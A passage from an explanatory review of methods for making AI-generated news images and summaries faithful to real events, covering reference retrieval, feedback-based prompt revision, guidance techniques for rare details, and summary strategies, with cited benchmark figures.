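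The values in the first row are low partly because the researchers had removed the easier prompts. For the Gemini and GPT generators, retrieved text helped more than retrieved pictures. Most of the questions about events concerned details such as the number, positions and interactions of objects, which a written report may describe better than a photograph of one participant.

The large gap between the last two rows suggests that better searching would help a lot. But even with references chosen by people, the Gemini generator got about one detail in six wrong. Each event prompt had about eight questions, so if the errors were independent, only 21% of pictures (0.825⁸) would have every detail right, compared with 0.4% with retrieved references.

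Like other checklists, these questions could miss invented details. GPT-5's average scores for each type of subject did agree closely with people's.

He et al. measured how much search and reasoning each contributed to their system. On tasks that depend on outside knowledge, Qwen-Image passed 2% of the time unaided, 11% with reasoning alone, 30% with search alone and 38% with both. A system can use reasoning to work out what a known fact implies for a picture, but someone or something has to find the fact first.

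### Choosing the right reference picture

Search remains difficult for newer systems. In Li and colleagues' test with prompts from July 2026 news, GPT-Image-2 scored 26.4 out of 100 with its built-in web search. Separate search systems built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 found a correct reference picture for only about half the prompts.

The 8-billion-parameter search model that Li and colleagues trained works in three stages. It first reads text about the subject to learn what distinguishes it. It then compares each candidate picture with those facts, the page the picture came from and the other candidates. Finally, if the right picture contains other objects, it crops them out, because generators tend to copy everything in a reference picture.

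This model found a correct reference for 67.2% of the prompts, compared with 51.5% for the best existing system. On the prompts with the most misleading search results, it succeeded 56.4% of the time, compared with about 40% for the systems built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. On 102 prompts where the model had cropped the reference, the crop raised the score for the subject's appearance by 3.8 points with Nano Banana Pro and 6.3 points with a Qwen generator.

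A stronger generator couldn't make up for poor references. Nano Banana Pro scored 58.9 with this model's references but only 31.6 with those from a weaker search model.

Retrieval can even make pictures worse. *AR-RAG* (2025) reports that, in two general tests of prompt-following, two earlier retrieval methods scored lower than the generators they were built on. One reason it gives is that a reference picture may contain only one of the objects in the prompt. When Tian and colleagues increased the number of search rounds from two to three, the generator's accuracy fell slightly, from 51.4% to 50.9%. They suggest that minor details and irrelevant pictures caused the drop.

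A newsroom with a suitable photograph of the event has little reason to use it as a reference for a generated picture, because it could publish the photograph itself and also satisfy rules like AP's. Grounding is more useful when the only photographs show the building before the fire, or when an artist is making an illustration that nobody will mistake for a photograph.

### Checking the finished picture

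A check can catch a missing detail only if the checker has information about that detail. *A Test-time Actor-Critic Approach to News Images Generation* describes a program in which one model writes an image prompt from a headline, then revises it using a second model's scores for the picture. People rated the resulting pictures 3.62 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.35 for pictures made in one attempt. The average was 3.30 when the first model wrote new prompts without the earlier scores, so the feedback seems to have helped more than the extra attempts.

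The scoring model receives only the headline. For the story about surfers and a blue whale, the last prompt included "exaggerated scale" and a whale with glowing skin, and the picture received the top score. A grand theatre in flames would probably also score well against a headline that mentioned only a theatre fire. It would be better to score the picture against the full report, with one question for each fact and a separate check for details the report doesn't support.

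Human supervision has the same weakness if the supervisors don't consult the sources. In the workflow that *Human-AI Collaboration Mechanism Study on AIGC Assisted Image Production for Special Coverage* (2025) describes, editors approve the prompts and select the pictures. A panel of 102 people rated the pictures for consistency and for how reliable they seemed as journalism, but a picture of the wrong theatre can seem reliable to anyone who doesn't know what the real one looks like.

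### When a generator ignores an unusual detail

Some methods make a generator more likely to draw an unusual combination that the prompt states. The best known is rare-to-frequent prompting, which Park, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Rare-to-Frequent* (2024). For the prompt "a bearded apple", a language model identifies "bearded" as the unusual attribute and finds a common phrase that includes it, such as "a bearded person". The generator then uses that phrase for part of the sampling. *Score Replacement with Bounded Deviation for Rare Prompt Generation* (2025) describes a version that starts with the most common prompt and switches toward the rare one as details form.

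For the Austral, the program might start with "a row of old shops on fire" and later switch to "a former theatre with a shopfront on fire". The first prompt would set the plain outline before the word "theatre" could add columns and a grand entrance, but the image might then show too little of the theatre.

*Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* tested the method on Stable Diffusion 3, with 40 prompts in each of the main categories. A language model scored how well the pictures showed the unusual attributes, and people rated them separately.

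| Type of prompt | AI score without the method | AI score with it | Human rating without it | Human rating with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual texture | 62.0 | 76.5 | 78.0 | 82.0 |
| Unusual property | 70.0 | 78.0 | 77.5 | 79.0 |
| Unusual scene | 61.5 | 61.0 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| Unusual shape | 87.5 | 79.5 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Relation between objects | 72.0 | 63.0 | 73.5 | 77.0 |

By the AI scores, the method improved textures and properties but worsened shapes and relations. The human raters gave slightly higher ratings in every category. The paper, which proposes a rival method, illustrates the harm with apples and pelicans that gained the right attribute but lost their shape. If the AI scores are right about relations, the method would be a poor choice for pictures where it matters who attacked whom.

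A newer generator may help as much as rare-to-frequent prompting. In the AI scores, Stable Diffusion 3.5 on its own scored at least as high as the older version with that prompting in eight of the ten categories.

The rival method strengthens the difference between the unusual subject and the ordinary one. At each step, it adds a term to the usual guided noise estimate, ε̂:

ε̂ + s · [ε(x, unusual) − ε(x, ordinary)]

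The two prompts might be "a hairy octopus" and "an octopus", so the bracket isolates the effect of "hairy", and the number s sets its strength. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, the AI score rose from 80.0 to 93.0 for unusual properties, but only from 74.0 to 76.5 for relations. Strong settings blurred the octopus's shape, so the program also imposes an outline taken from a picture of the ordinary subject. This could misrepresent a damaged theatre, because the outline of an ordinary theatre would restore the parts it had lost. An outline from a photograph of the real building would be safer.

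In Kang and Zwicker (2026), in *DCR*, the program instead weakens the pull of the common version. A language model rewrites the prompt with the unusual part replaced, so that "a snowy beach" becomes "a tropical beach". Let c be the original prompt and c′ the common one. The program calculates the usual guidance, Δ, and its difference from the guidance toward the common version, a:

Δ = w · [ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)]

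a = w′ · [ε(x, c′) − ε(x, ∅)] − Δ

If Δ points partly in the direction of a, the program removes some or all of that part. Suppose Δ pushes a picture 1 unit toward a working theatre and 2 toward a derelict one, while guidance toward the common version pushes it 6 units toward the working theatre and 1 toward the derelict one. Subtracting the first push from the second gives a = (5, −1). Removing all of Δ's component along a leaves a push of about 0.4 units toward the working theatre and 2.1 toward the derelict one.

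Kang and Zwicker tested this correction on 400 prompts with the video generator Mochi. GPT-4o classified 47% of the videos made without the correction as having reverted to the common version, compared with 31% of those made with it. These figures may somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because a model from the same family as GPT-4o wrote the common prompts.

A negative prompt, the usual way to exclude something, steers the generator away from a description. Here it reduced the share of reversions only to 44%, and the videos matched their prompts less well overall. Steering away from a tropical beach also removes features that a snowy beach shares with it. For a rainbow at night, the video was nearly black.

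The correction had a similar problem. In 29% of the failures that Kang and Zwicker analysed, it removed parts of the scene that both versions shared. In another 25% it was too weak to displace the common version, and in 24% it had almost no effect. In 12%, the video reverted to a common version other than the one in the rewritten prompt.

These methods all depend on identifying the unusual detail and a suitable common counterpart, which a language model can partly do. *ADAPT* (2026), which builds on rare-to-frequent prompting, reports better results with common prompts written by GPT-4o than with ones chosen by experts. But none of these methods checks whether the unusual detail is true, so they would also make a mistake in the prompt more likely to appear in the picture.

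### Keeping unusual facts in a summary

Quoting, checking and asking for unusual facts each affect a different stage of summarising. The table continues the invented example of a detail that can be lost at selection, in rewording or in a conflict with the model's prior. Its assumptions are that copying is exact, that a checker corrects every contradiction but accepts vague wording, and that asking for unusual facts raises the detail's chance of being selected to 80%.

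| Method | Selected | Survives rewording | Survives the prior | Reaches the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 50% | 90% | 77% | 35% |
| Check claims against the article | 50% | 90% | 100% | 45% |
| Quote the article | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Ask for unusual facts | 80% | 90% | 77% | 55% |
| Ask for unusual facts and quote them | 80% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

Quoting the article would have kept the firefighter and the guard in their proper roles in the story about the Regal cinema. But a quotation like "A firefighter punched a security guard" is too short, because it leaves out that the guard was trying to go back inside and that the police were the source. Quoting also copies any errors in the article.

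Breaking a story into separate parts can damage the links between them. In the oral-history study by Park and colleagues, the AI judge gave the continuous summaries 4.48 out of 5 for preserving the order and causes of events, and the separate scenes 3.03. The scenes also scored lower for keeping dates, places, names and relationships accurate (3.53 compared with 3.98), even though the system that produced them included a fact-checking step. That step may still have helped, but it didn't make up for the several other differences between the systems.

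A claim checker that only compares the summary's claims against the article can't detect that the summary never mentions the carpets. It also has to list the article's facts and look for each one in the summary. A short summary will omit most of them, so an editor or a model still has to decide which omissions matter.

Asking for the unusual facts addresses that decision directly. A useful instruction would be specific, such as "List the facts in this article that would not be true of most cinema fires, and quote the sentence that supports each one." General instructions are less dependable. Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models to avoid inaccuracies made most of them overgeneralise more, and prompt rewriting in IMPLICIT-Bench worked well only when the stereotype to counter had already been identified.

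Asking a model for unusual facts could also lead it to exaggerate an ordinary fact or give too much space to a trivial oddity. Requiring a supporting quotation makes exaggeration easier to spot, but it doesn't help decide whether the carpets deserve more space than the injured guard.

### Why variety is not accuracy

Some training methods restore the variety that fine-tuning removes. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, separate the choice of what to write about from the way a model writes it:

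P(y | x) = Σ_z R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and z is a set of short tags, such as the topic, place and people. R gives the probability of each set of tags, and Q gives the probability of an answer given those tags.

During the main stage of training, the model learns from documents with such tags before each passage. During fine-tuning, it sees tagged example answers, but the program excludes nearly all the tags from the training signal, so the model learns how to answer while largely keeping its earlier range of tags. When someone later asks for a story, the model first generates tags, such as "LOCATION:Baghdad", and then a story that fits them.

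Springer and colleagues measured variety as entropy, which is higher when stories are spread more evenly over more places, characters and so on. For models with 2.5 billion parameters, the base model scored 8.56, ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 6.88, and the version with tags scored 8.30. The method closed about 85% of the gap between the ordinary fine-tuned model and the base model, with almost no change in average accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

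This is a good result for fiction, where a story set in Baghdad is no less correct than one set in a forest. For the Collingwood fire, the same procedure might produce one account of a derelict theatre, one of a crowded theatre and three others. If the five accounts contradict one another, at most one can match the fire, and comparing them isn't enough to identify it. Verbalized Sampling would add a probability to each account, but without a source, that probability would reflect how common that kind of fire is.

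In the example with four details, two of them unusual, a picture generated from a prompt that mentions only a theatre fire has a 2.6% chance of matching the real fire in full. Five independent pictures have a 12% chance of including a match. But picking one of the five at random still gives a 2.6% chance of a match, and picking the version that appears most often will tend to select the usual fire. The extra pictures help only if a person or program can compare them with evidence.

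Springer and colleagues recommend tags for choices that the prompt leaves open and that a user wants to vary. In a news report, what happened determines those choices. The tags could still be useful if an editor filled them in from a reliable source, for example "building: derelict", instead of letting the model sample them.

### Details that nobody has recorded

No method can recover a detail that is absent from the prompt, the sources and the model. If two fires are identical except that the roof collapsed in one, and nothing available to the program distinguishes them, the program must show a collapsed roof with the same probability, q, for both. It is right with probability q for the fire with the collapsed roof and 1 − q for the other, which averages 50% whatever the value of q.

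If 80% of roofs survive, a program that always shows an intact roof will be right 80% of the time, but it will be wrong about every fire in which the roof collapsed. A photograph or a witness could correct this error, but more computing power or a better sampling method can't. Without such evidence, a writer can report that the roof's condition is unknown, while a realistic picture of the whole building must show the roof in some condition.
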